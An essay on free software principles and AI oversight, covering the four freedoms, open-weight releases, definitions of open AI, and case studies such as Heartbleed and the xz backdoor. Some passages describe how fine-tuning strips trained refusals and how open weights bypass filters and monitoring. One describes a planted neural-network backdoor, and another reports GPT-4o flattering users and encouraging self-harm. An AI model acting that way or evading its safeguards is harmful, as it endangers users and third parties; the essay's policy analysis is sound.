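# Free Software Principles and the Oversight of AI Systems

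## What does the free software movement ask for, and why would it matter to AI oversight?

Free software is software that its users may run, study, change and share. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, so a company may sell a free program, and many programs that cost nothing don't qualify. Richard Stallman, an American programmer, started the movement in 1983, when he announced GNU, a project to write a whole operating system that anyone could copy and change. Two years later he founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which still runs the campaign. Millions of computers now use GNU, mostly with Linux.

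The movement traces its origin to a printer, a story Jason Self tells in his FSF article *Your digital life isn't yours* (2025). The Artificial Intelligence Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a new Xerox laser printer that kept jamming. Stallman wanted to change its program to alert people on the network whenever it jammed, but the source code was secret. A programmer at another university had a copy but had signed a non-disclosure agreement and refused to share it. So a fault that annoyed everybody went unfixed, although Stallman was able and willing to fix it.

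Most people who use AI today use models that a handful of companies own and run on their own computers, and these users cannot read or change the models. Advocates of free software see this as the same problem as the printer, on a far larger scale. Many people who worry about the misuse of AI think it protects everyone else, in part, that users cannot change the model. The two groups disagree about who should have oversight, meaning the ability to see what a system does, correct it and stop it.

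### The four freedoms

The standard definition is in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* A program is free if its users have all of these:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to share copies.
- Freedom 3: to share their changed versions.

The freedoms are numbered from zero because the first one was added later. Around 1990 the list had three entries and left out the right to run the program at all. When the movement noticed the omission, it put that right first and kept the old numbers for the others.

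Freedoms 1 and 3 depend on source code, the text that programmers write. Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, likens the language they use to English combined with algebra. Another program turns source code into an executable, a long series of numbers that a computer runs efficiently but a person can hardly read. Someone who has only the executable can use the program but has little hope of understanding or changing it. The GNU Project defines source code as the preferred form of the program for making changes in, so deliberately scrambled code does not count. People disagree about what the equivalent would be for an AI model and whether it includes the training data. The FSF (2022) conceded in its members' bulletin that it did not yet have "an elegant definition".

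Some details of the free software definition matter more for AI than they did for printers. Freedom 0 lets users run a program for any purpose, so a licence that forbids harmful uses does not meet the definition. Users need not tell the developer or anyone else what they do with the program, and they may keep their modified versions private. The developer may not revoke these freedoms unless the user has done something wrong.

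Freedom 0 does not, however, guarantee that a program will do what its user wants. The GNU Project concludes that code that arbitrarily rejects certain inputs does not violate software freedom, because users who have freedoms 1 and 3 can remove that code and share the modified program. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent would not violate software freedom, but stopping users from removing the refusal would.

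### Copyleft, locked devices and other people's servers

Much of the movement's legal work has gone into making sure that a free program is still free when it reaches the user. If an author puts a program in the public domain, a company may improve it and sell the improved version without the source code, and the company's customers get none of the freedoms the author meant them to have. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains the remedy, called copyleft. The author keeps the copyright and lets everyone copy and change the program, on condition that anyone who redistributes it, changed or not, passes on the same freedoms. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL). A program can be free without copyleft, but then nothing requires later versions to be free.

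A manufacturer can get around this through hardware, by publishing the source code of the software in its device, as the licence requires, but building the device to run only versions that carry the manufacturer's own cryptographic signature. The owner can read and edit the code but cannot run the edited version on the device. The movement calls this "tivoization", after the TiVo video recorder, where it first encountered the practice. Stallman recalled in Hall (2026), *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*, that computers built specifically to restrict their owners were rare when he began. Version 3 of the GPL, which the FSF published in June 2007, forbids tivoization. According to the GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3*, the distributor must provide whatever a user needs to install modified software on the device, including cryptographic keys if necessary. The rule reflects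 the view that a right to change a program is meaningless if the changed version can never replace the original.

Copyleft and unlocked hardware both assume that the user has a copy of the program. Often the user has none, because the program runs on somebody else's server. Stallman calls it "service as a software substitute" when people do their own computing on a server that somebody else controls. His *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* gives a test for what counts as your own computing. A task counts if you could do all of it without contacting anyone else's machine, given free copies of every program it needs, all the data, and computers as powerful as you liked. Translating a letter meets this test, so a translation website is a service as a software substitute. Buying from a shop does not, because the shop has to take part. Neither does editing Wikipedia, because the computing belongs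 to the joint project. Stallman considers renting a server acceptable if you choose the software on it.

He regards such services as worse than ordinary closed programs. The operator receives the user's data without planting spyware and can change the program at any moment without asking. The user does not even have an unreadable executable to examine. Running free software on the operator's servers does not help the users, because it gives freedom only to the operator.

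Asking a hosted chatbot to draft a letter or repair some code fits the definition closely. Ian Kelling (2021) said the same of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, in a comment on *GitHub is my copilot*. Another reader replied that even if Copilot were entirely free software, the disk space and processors needed to retrain it would be out of reach. Stallman partly answers this in his essay, where he counts a service as a substitute even if you use it because you cannot get the computer you would need. His position is consistent, but it leaves many users with a right they have no means to exercise, although retraining from scratch is not the only way to change a model.

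### A moral argument and a practical one

Stallman argues that people need control over the programs they use because they carry out more and more of their lives through them, and being free means having control over one's own life. If users don't control a program, its developer does, and exercises power over them through it. Stallman holds that this power is unjust in itself, even when the developer means well. He adds that it corrupts, and points to a GNU directory that listed around 600 malicious functions in proprietary software as of April 2023. Freedoms 0 and 1 give each user individual control. Freedoms 2 and 3 give groups of users collective control, which matters because most people cannot program and depend on others to read and repair the code for them.

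The choice may not be so stark. Competitors and courts also limit what a developer can do, and users who can't program control a free program only as far as someone else is willing to help them. Stallman considers contracts, at least for servers, but argues that a contract protects only customers who could detect a breach and actually sue over it. With a hosted AI model, the main difficulty is detecting the breach.

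Stallman also doesn't demand that people share programs they write and use privately. He thinks they wrong nobody by keeping them. By that standard, an AI company would do nothing wrong by training a model and keeping it for its own use, but it would do wrong if it handed out copies without the four freedoms or invited people to do their computing on its server.

In 1998 part of the free software community broke away and adopted the name "open source". The Open Source Initiative's *OSI Launch* (2007), a web copy of the announcement that the programmer Eric Raymond issued in November 1998, bases the campaign's case for such software on the practical grounds of "reliability, cost, and strategic business risk". The campaign argues that a program gets better if many people can read and alter it. The two camps approve of nearly the same licences and often work on the same projects, but they disagree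 about what to do with a closed program that works well. Stallman writes in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* that the open source enthusiast will be surprised and ask for a copy, while the free software activist will turn it down and support a free replacement.

The practical argument for open AI models depends on evidence. If openness did not lead people to find and fix more faults, open source advocates would lose their main reason for wanting it. Such evidence has little bearing on Stallman's argument, which would still hold if closed models were proven to work better. But his argument concerns what developers owe users, and by itself it does not settle what either group owes anyone else.

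The movement has divided again, now over AI. Danny O'Brien's *On the Cordon Sanitaire between Free Software and AI* (2026) describes volunteers who fend off bots that scrape their code and who resent companies for training on it without regard for its licences. Some projects refuse code that a language model has written or edited, and some activists call for a boycott of projects that accept it. O'Brien, who has long sympathised with the movement, thinks this is bad tactics and the wrong direction. He sees AI as the culmination of what free software set out to do, and wants the movement to adopt it and to campaign for AI output that nobody can own. The FSF therefore does not speak for everyone who writes free software when it demands freedom in machine learning.

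### Models, weights and safeguards

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns input into output. The developer sets the weights by training the model rather than by writing them by hand. The weights start at arbitrary values. The developer has the model predict each next fragment of a word in an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions adjusts the weights to make the right answers slightly more likely. Over trillions of fragments, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and a good deal of skill. In a second stage, called post-training, the developer uses examples and feedback to make the model follow instructions and decline certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can then train the finished model further. This is called fine-tuning, and it needs far less data and computing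 power than the original training.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on such models, points out that developers often call a release "open" when they share the weights but withhold other critical parts, such as the training data. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users send it text over a network and get text back. Most of the strongest models are available only this way.

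Developers of hosted models rely on three kinds of safeguards against harmful use. They train the model to refuse some requests, use separate programs to filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts so that they can cut off customers who probe for help with a crime. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the strategy of layering these safeguards so that one catches what another misses. In tests, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got through about half the time.

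Publishing a model's weights affects each layer of safeguards differently. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch off any filter that comes with an open-weight model, and that developers generally cannot monitor users because the model no longer runs on systems the developers can observe. Trained refusals are part of the released weights, but fine-tuning changes those weights and can weaken or remove the refusals.

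### Seeing, correcting and stopping

The four freedoms bear on the parts of oversight unequally, and each of them also gives a user some way past a safeguard.

| Freedom | Oversight it could serve | Safeguard it could bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 0: run for any purpose | Seeing, since anyone can test the model without permission; stopping, for one's own copy | Account monitoring |
| 1: study and change | Seeing how the model works; correcting it | Trained refusals and filters |
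| 2: share copies | Seeing, since a second examiner can check the first one's findings | Account monitoring, and the developer's power to withdraw the model |
| 3: share changed versions | Correcting, since a repair reaches people who could not have made it | Trained refusals, since a version without them reaches people who could not have removed them |

The software freedoms help people see what is in an AI system, how it behaves, and whether its maker described it honestly. But they also make it harder to see how people use the system, because under them users don't have to tell anyone what they are doing.

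Software freedom helps least with stopping an AI system. The freedom to run a program as you wish includes the freedom not to run it, and no company can switch off your copy or quietly replace it. But you can't stop anyone else's copy either. This was always true of free text editors and compilers, and few people minded because other people's copies of those programs pose little threat.

### Who is overseeing whom

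Much of the argument about open AI goes wrong because people on either side have different pairs of parties in mind.

The free software movement is concerned with the power developers have over users. Self gives the example of an American farmer who buys a John Deere tractor for hundreds of thousands of dollars and cannot repair it because the manufacturer controls its software. Giving the farmer the four freedoms would resolve this complaint.

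People who worry about misuse are thinking of what a user may do to third parties. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The difficulty in this case is that the developer has no power over the user. The movement's own examples also involve third parties, as when Self asks who is accountable if a biased algorithm denies someone housing. But the user of that algorithm is presumably the landlord or the letting agency. The four freedoms would entitle the landlord to inspect and change the program, but not the rejected tenant, unless a copy had also reached the public.

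The public also has power over developers, which citizens exercise mostly through governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary. In 2022, the FSF argued about the European Union's draft AI law that regulation cannot work while the code stays secret, because the regulated organisation "ends up policing its own actions". This argument supports giving someone outside the organisation access to the code, but not necessarily everyone, since an inspector with legal powers could also read it.

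A dispute in California in September 2026 shows how the three concerns can conflict. Governor Gavin Newsom sought public control over developers by ordering a study of whether the state should require them to build an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", into their most advanced models. His office followed up with *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Hall reports in *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026) that Greg Farough, the FSF's campaigns manager, objected not to the switch itself but to leaving it with the companies or with an independent body that checks on them: "We cannot allow such centralization of power over our computing to become commonplace." Hall takes him to mean that only the person using the software should be able to activate the switch, and thinks he should mean this even if he does not. That rule is sensible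 for a user who fears the developer, but it does not protect the victim of a user who chooses to leave the model running.

### Two hypotheses

People who want to extend the software freedoms to AI expect this to spread oversight among many people. At present, the developer of a closed model decides what outsiders can learn about it, which faults to fix, and when to change or withdraw it. If the weights are public, independent researchers can examine the model, people who dislike the developer's fixes can make their own, and governments don't have to rely on the developer's claims. There are already signs of this. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

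Their opponents expect the same freedoms to let users remove safeguards that protect other people. A refusal, a filter or a suspended account works only if the person it restrains cannot undo it, and the four freedoms amount to a right to undo it. Even a few malicious users could do this and share their modified versions with others. Developers also cannot recall a flawed model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

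The two hypotheses can both be true. Casper and colleagues accept the main premise of each, since they trace both the benefits and the dangers of open weights to the absence of central control. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. It depends on whether outsiders with access actually look and find things the developer missed or concealed, how well the safeguards on hosted models hold, and how much a released model adds to what a malicious person could already do without it.

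## What must people be given before they can inspect and change an AI model?

The GNU Project defines source code as the form of a program that people would prefer to make changes in. For ordinary software, this is the text that programmers write, and anyone who has it can inspect, change and rebuild the program.

What people need depends on whether they want to correct a model, trace its errors or rebuild it. Suppose a chatbot keeps giving out a clinic's old telephone number. Someone with the weights can fine-tune them to correct the number, without retraining the whole model. Finding out where the number came from requires the training data, because nobody can look that up in billions of weights. Rebuilding the model without the faulty web page requires the data, the training code and a great deal of computing power.

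When someone on a GNU mailing list asked whether models were "just data" or more like executables, Stallman (2023) tentatively concluded that the question wasn't crucial. He reasoned that the model is part of what controls the system's behaviour, so developers ought to release it under a free licence. Hardly anyone in the later disputes denies that people need the weights, but participants disagree about whether people also need the training data.

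### A definition that leaves out the data

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the code that prepared the data. The developer can keep the data itself private, but must provide enough "data information" that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system" (BigDATAwire, 2024). This means describing all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, and explaining where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it.

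The Initiative argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, because researchers study the data but do not necessarily use it when they modify a finished model. It also fears that a stricter rule would confine open AI to a "tiny" niche, even smaller than the one open source occupies in ordinary software.

The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written about an earlier draft, gives examples of problems a stricter rule would cause. The Pile, a collection of text used to train a very open family of models called Pythia, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. Sharing it appears to be legal in Japan, but its status in the European Union is unclear. If openness depended on the data, Pythia might be open source in one country and not in another, or might have stopped being open source when the Pile went offline. Some training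 methods never produce a dataset. In federated learning, a model learns from data that stays on many separate machines. The Initiative also suspects that closed developers trained on the same legally doubtful material. They are much harder to sue because they don't publish it, so a rule requiring publication would burden the more honest developers.

These are good reasons not to make a developer break the law in order to qualify, but weaker reasons for letting it withhold data that it could lawfully share. The Open Source Initiative's explanations are not quite consistent on this point. Its *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* includes "all legally shareable data" among the things people need in order to modify a system, although the definition asks only for information about the data.

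A description of the training data is also less useful for oversight than the data itself. An outsider might learn from the description that a model was trained on medical forums, but couldn't use it to search for one patient's posts or check that the description was true.

The Open Source Initiative decided what to require partly by voting. According to its *Why Artificial Intelligence needs to be Open Source*, working groups studied four AI systems and voted on which components people would need in order to exercise the four freedoms. A component counted as required if it got more than twice the average number of votes. Datasets ranked below both training code and transparency about the data. The votes are reasonable evidence of what practitioners think they need, but they can't show that users will never need the other components.

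Some critics find even this definition too strict. According to a slide deck from the OSPO Alliance (2025), they object that people have made thousands of new versions of Meta's Llama models without seeing the training code, and that none of the top commercial releases meets the definition.

### The case for free data

Under the Free Software Foundation's preliminary position, summarised in its *Free Software Supporter* (2024), a machine learning application is free only if its software is free and its training data and related scripts also respect the four freedoms. In a February 2025 talk for the Foundation, *Free Software Foundation’s criteria for free machine learning applications*, Kooyman and Siewicz added that users must be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further.

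In the recording of the talk, the Free Software Foundation (2025) argued that further training cannot remove a bias that a model has already learned, so people must be able to start training again from the beginning. The speakers were not certain of this, since they also listed it among the questions they still wanted experts to answer. Further training does change how models behave, but it is harder to establish that an unwanted tendency is gone and hasn't merely stopped showing up in tests.

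The Foundation recognises only two categories, free and nonfree. It does not want a label for models that are almost free, because it thinks exceptions would gradually weaken the standard. This creates a difficulty with useful systems whose training data nobody should publish. An audience member raised the example of software that detects images of child sexual abuse, which has to learn from such images. For a system trained on private medical records, the Foundation says that the application is nonfree but that using it could be "ethically excusable". That seems to me the more honest approach, since it doesn't pretend that users have control they lack.

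The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free software projects, has an even more demanding ideal. Its *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) describes a coding assistant whose software, weights and training data are all public under free licences, and which people would use only to write free software. Making that restriction on use a licence condition would violate freedom 0, but the Conservancy presents the statement as a goal rather than a definition.

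Bradley Kühn of the Conservancy objected above all to the timing. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) complained that the Initiative had refused to require data because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. He thought this let the first companies in the market set a standard that the Initiative could never tighten once they relied on it. He wanted the document withdrawn and reissued as recommendations. He considers free, public training data the ideal, but doesn't claim to know what compromise, if any, is acceptable, and expects that to take at least a decade to work out.

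Some models would have qualified even if the Initiative had required developers to publish their datasets. Pythia and OLMo passed when the Initiative tested its draft in 2024, and the developers of both had done so. But those datasets were legally doubtful and would not have satisfied the Conservancy, which wants every text in them to carry a free licence.

### The appeal to Anthropic

In March 2026, the Foundation set out what it wants from developers in an appeal to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* describes the background, a class action called Bartz v. Anthropic that accused the company of downloading books from pirate archives to train its models. The court ruled that training on the books was fair use, which American copyright law permits, but left open whether the downloading was legal. The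 Foundation received a settlement notice because it holds the copyright to one of the books, *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Stallman.

In an appeal quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the Free Software Foundation urged Anthropic and other developers to give every user the complete training inputs, the complete model, the training settings and the source code. "Threatens" is too strong, because the Foundation wrote only that it would ask for user freedom as compensation if it took part in a copyright lawsuit and found that Anthropic had violated the Foundation's licence.

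Copyright gives the Foundation little leverage. The fair use ruling weakens any claim that the book's licence extends to the model. One Slashdot reader also pointed out that even if the model were a derived work, copyleft protects people who receive a copy, and Anthropic's customers never receive one. But the episode is good evidence for the Foundation's wider argument, because the Foundation learned through a lawsuit that its own book was in the training data, and no user of Claude could have looked this up.

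As of December 2026, the Foundation appears not to have published final criteria. Its appeal lists what the Foundation wants but does not settle what to do about private data.

### Debian and the spam filter

Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, had to consider what this would mean for its packages. Its guidelines were the basis for the original Open Source Definition, and only software that meets them can enter "main", the archive section that makes up the official system. In Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), the developer Mo Zhou proposed keeping out any model that came without its original training data or training program, even if the weights had a free licence. Eight other developers seconded the proposal.

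Sam Hartman, another Debian developer, answered with the example of his own spam filter in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025). He trains the filter by feeding it messages. When it makes a mistake, he feeds it more, which adjusts the existing model. He hasn't kept all the old messages and doesn't need them, so by the traditional test the trained filter itself is a reasonable candidate for the preferred form for modification.

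Hartman's larger worry was that no developer could make a good spam filter free under the strict rule, because spammers hold the copyright in their messages and won't license them to people trying to block them. In a later message, *Draft* (2025), he argued that Debian had previously rejected particular programs because a copyright holder could have granted permission and wouldn't, but had never ruled out a whole type of software. He believed software freedom has to be a standard that a dedicated developer can reach.

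Allbery (2025), in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, argued that counting a model as its own source once the training data is gone creates a loophole, because a developer can qualify by deleting the data. Debian has made exceptions for old documents whose source was lost, but Allbery thought it very unlikely to accept a compiled program whose author had destroyed the source on purpose. He added that the guidelines are meant to give people source code that is useful to them, as well as to put everyone on an equal footing.

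In *Draft*, Aigars Mahinovs (2025) proposed a compromise close to the Open Source Initiative's position. It would treat information about the data as the source, and the data itself as an intermediate product. If a model was too expensive to reproduce, people would also have to be able to modify the trained version directly. This second condition is useful because instructions for rebuilding a model don't help anyone change it if nobody can afford to follow them.

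There were practical obstacles too. One participant in the *General Resolution* (2025) discussion said the cost of hosting the raw data was a main argument against Zhou's proposal. geofft (2025), a reader commenting on *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, noted that plenty of public data is not free, such as text under a non-commercial licence, and that training often depends on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software.

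Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, explaining in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared" to vote. In the same message, Zhou challenged Hartman's side with a plan to plant a backdoor in a small neural network, using a Raspberry Pi, and ask people to repair the network by editing its numbers. The spam filter shows that people can improve a model without its original data, but not that they can find something a previous owner hid in it.

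In August 2026, Debian voted on LLM usage in the project and allowed contributors to use generative AI "responsibly". Debian has not settled which models belong in the main section of its archive.

### What developers actually release

Four releases from the second half of 2025 show how much the contents of a release can vary. Olmo 3, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from Swiss public universities, are fully open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, are open-weight models. A model's size is its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights.

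| Release | Weights | Training code | Training data | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Final model and earlier stages | Yes | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | Final model and earlier stages | Yes | Public sources, with scripts to rebuild the selection | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 117 billion | Final model | No | No | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | Final model | No | No | MIT, with a condition for very large businesses |

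Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard licences that let people use, change and share a work for any purpose. Moonshot's extra condition requires the largest commercial users to display the model's name. So the licences differ much less than the contents of the releases do, and a user who read only the licence would learn little about what they could inspect.

Olmo 3 and Apertus would probably meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. The other two would not, because they lack the training code and the data information. None of the four is likely to satisfy the Conservancy, since even the published datasets consist largely of web pages whose authors never chose a free licence. European Union law has a different test of openness.

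All four releases provide the essential part for correcting a model's behaviour. Only the first two let an outsider trace a behaviour to the text that may have caused it, or compare the model at different stages of training.

### What it costs to use these rights

The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each therefore needs 500 gigabytes, plus working memory for a conversation. Six 80-gigabyte AI processors can't hold that much, so in practice the owner needs a server with eight. If each processor rents for $2 an hour, the server costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 for a year of continuous use.

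Smaller models are far cheaper to run. At 4 bits, gpt-oss-120b takes about 59 gigabytes and fits on one such processor. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would take 16 gigabytes and fit on a good graphics card in a home computer.

Retraining Olmo 3 from scratch would cost about $1.6 million in computing. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text. Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters and learned from roughly six trillion fragments, so its training required a little over 10²⁴ operations. A processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 800,000 hours, at $2 an hour. This estimate covers one successful run and excludes staff, failed attempts and data preparation. The text would fill about 24 terabytes, which helps explain why Debian's volunteers worried about hosting it.

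Fine-tuning the same model on ten million fragments would, by the same arithmetic, take about 80 minutes of one processor's time and cost less than $3. It would require several processors or a memory-saving method, but would still cost very little compared with retraining. Most people who change a model will fine-tune it rather than retrain it, whatever the definitions require.

### Rights that other people exercise for you

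Hardly anyone has $1.6 million to spend on removing a bias by retraining a model, and many people can't afford the server for a trillion-parameter model either. The right to retrain may therefore seem to be only a formality, and the campaign for free training data may seem to benefit mainly other AI companies.

The free software movement tells people who cannot program that they can choose somebody they trust to do the work for them, and it can say the same to people who cannot inspect or change a model themselves. This works fairly well for running and fine-tuning models. Several companies can offer the same open-weight model, so a customer who dislikes one company can move to another. People who have never trained a model can download one of the thousands of modified versions of Llama, and a library or a patients' association could pay for a version that suited its members.

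Only a company, a government or a well-funded institute is likely to retrain a model, and it will have its own priorities. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, a large model, but a Swiss citizen who wanted a different one would still have to persuade them. Users who rely on a hosting company also give up some of the control that open weights were supposed to provide, because they can't easily tell which version the company is running.

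Institutions that cannot afford the computing needed to train a model can share the cost, and the price may fall. But if the developer keeps the training data secret, no institution can repeat the original training, however much money it has. This is the best argument for publishing whatever data the law allows, even if only a few organisations will ever use it. Everyone else would still depend on one of those organisations deciding that the work is worth doing, and no licence can oblige them to do it.

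## When source code is open to all, do its faults get found?

Part of the case for open AI models comes from ordinary software, where publishing the source code is supposed to let other people find faults the developer missed. If this fails for code, it is unlikely to work for model weights, which are much harder to read.

The best-known version of the claim comes from Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond drew on the history of Linux and on an email software project he ran as an experiment. He named the claim Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In a longer version, he argued that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone.

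### How many readers are enough?

Suppose that each of *n* reviewers has the same probability *p* of finding a particular fault, and that they work independently. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of finding a fault, ten reviewers will find it about 10% of the time and a hundred will find it about 63% of the time. It takes about 300 reviewers to reach 95%.

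Here n counts only people who look at the faulty code, not everyone who installs the program. Paul McKenney, a Linux developer, asks in *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) how many people will look at your code, and how many of them will be experienced and clever enough to find your bugs. His own experience of review was good. After posting one of his first Linux patches, he had to revise it so many times that he isn't sure he ever got to test it. But few projects attract as many expert reviewers as Linux.

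The formula also assumes that reviewers miss things independently, but people with the same training and tools tend to miss the same things. Suppose none of these reviewers knows how to look for half of all faults, and each has a 2% chance of finding each of the others. The average chance of finding a fault is still 1%, but a hundred reviewers now find only about 43% of the faults, and no number of them will find more than half. One reviewer with different training could add more than another hundred of the same kind. Reviewers in a large crowd can also become less careful if everyone assumes that somebody else has already checked.

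### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that much of the web uses to encrypt connections. According to nk497's Slashdot post *Heartbleed Coder*, the project logged a change by the German developer Robin Seggelmann on New Year's Eve 2011. The change added a "heartbeat", which lets two computers check that their connection is still alive. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back.

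Seggelmann forgot to make the program check the stated length. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory. This could include passwords and encryption keys.

Stephen Henson, a core OpenSSL developer, reviewed the change and missed the error too. The Register (2014) concluded that perhaps only these two people had studied the code before other companies built it into their products. Even if each had a 50% chance of noticing such an error, both would miss it a quarter of the time.

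The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL reached users in March 2012 and remained unfixed for just over two years. Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, then found it independently. Mehta was auditing OpenSSL's source code, while the Codenomicon engineers were improving a tool that tests programs from outside. Mehta's audit required access to the source code, but Codenomicon's method can also work on closed software.

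Steve Marquess, who ran the OpenSSL foundation, wrote on his blog that the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. He thought it needed at least six full-time developers. Visible code is no help, he told the magazine, "if no one has the time/inclination/motivation to actually look at it". More money would not have solved this at once. In a post that Zeus News reproduced, Marquess wrote that the foundation held about $100,000 in signed contracts that no qualified developer was free to work on.

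### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was a mistake, but in 2024 somebody deliberately planted a backdoor (a hidden way into a computer) in xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include.

A volunteer called Lasse Collin had maintained xz largely alone. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches, while other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly. Collin eventually gave Jia Tan the power to change the code and publish releases. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described how the attack worked:

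1. The attacker added two compressed files to the public repository, disguised as test data. They contained most of the malicious code in scrambled form.
2. The attacker added a line to a build script, but only in the packaged archives that Linux distributions download. The line was not in the repository.
3. When a distribution built xz from the archive, this line extracted a hidden script from the test files. The script checked that it was running on the right kind of Linux system, as part of a Debian or Red Hat-style package build, and then inserted the backdoor.
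4. On Debian and several other systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads a library from xz. The backdoor used this to take over the function that checks a user's key.

Someone who read only the repository would not have seen the line that started the attack. The repository did contain the test files, but people expect compressed test data to be unreadable. A very suspicious reader might have noticed that no test in the first affected version used them. Checking the archive's digital signature would not have helped either, because the attacker evidently had the signing key, as Liguori (2024) pointed out in the discussion that followed Freund's report.

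Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on machines running a development version of Debian were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen unexplained errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to xz, at first suspecting only Debian's copy, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The two affected versions of xz had come out in the previous five weeks, and most distributions that had adopted them had done so only in pre-releases.

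The openness of the code helped Freund, who compared the archive with the repository and showed exactly what the attacker had changed. But he wasn't reviewing xz, and he says he is not a security researcher. If the backdoor had run faster, he might never have looked. The attacker had already tried to remove the memory errors in the second version. The project's openness to new contributors had also let the attacker join.

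### Clean source, corrupt program

Even someone who reads every line of a program's source may miss a backdoor, because the computer runs the executable, not the source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how this could happen in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

A compiler is a program that turns source code into an executable. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret way in. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added a second alteration. Whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it put both alterations into that copy. Thompson could then delete them from the source. The source of both programs was now clean, but every compiler built with the old one still contained the alterations. He concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

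According to notes by thaliaarchi in *Trusting Trust*, Thompson really did put a backdoor in a compiler. As with xz, a small side effect exposed it. The compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, which led a colleague to the backdoor.

Reproducible builds are a partial answer. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source and the same tools gets the same executable, bit for bit. Developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation. Several people can then build the program separately and compare their results with the published copy. If it differs, someone may have tampered with it.

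This does not work if everybody uses the same corrupt compiler. David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, proposed a remedy in his doctoral dissertation. You compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean and its builds are reproducible, the second compilation should produce an exact copy of it. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to escape detection.

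Reproducible builds alone would not have stopped the xz attack, since everyone who built from the official archive would have got the same backdoor. Somebody also had to compare the archive with the repository. Daniel Stenberg founded and leads curl, a data transfer program on billions of devices. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) lists reproducible releases among curl's defences. Curl also bans unreadable binary files from its repository, which would have kept out the files that hid the xz backdoor.

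### Is open code safer than closed code?

Open and closed code are hard to compare fairly, because outsiders can search open code for faults but often learn of faults in closed code only when its owner admits to them. *Increased security through open source* (2008) cites evidence that open projects release patches almost twice as fast as closed ones, but this advantage applies only after somebody finds a flaw.

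Another result seems to contradict Linus's law. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) reports a study in which files that nine or more developers had changed were sixteen times more likely to contain a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can exploit. But people who change a file are not necessarily reviewing it, and large, complicated files probably attract both more developers and more faults. The study also compared files with each other rather than open software with closed software.

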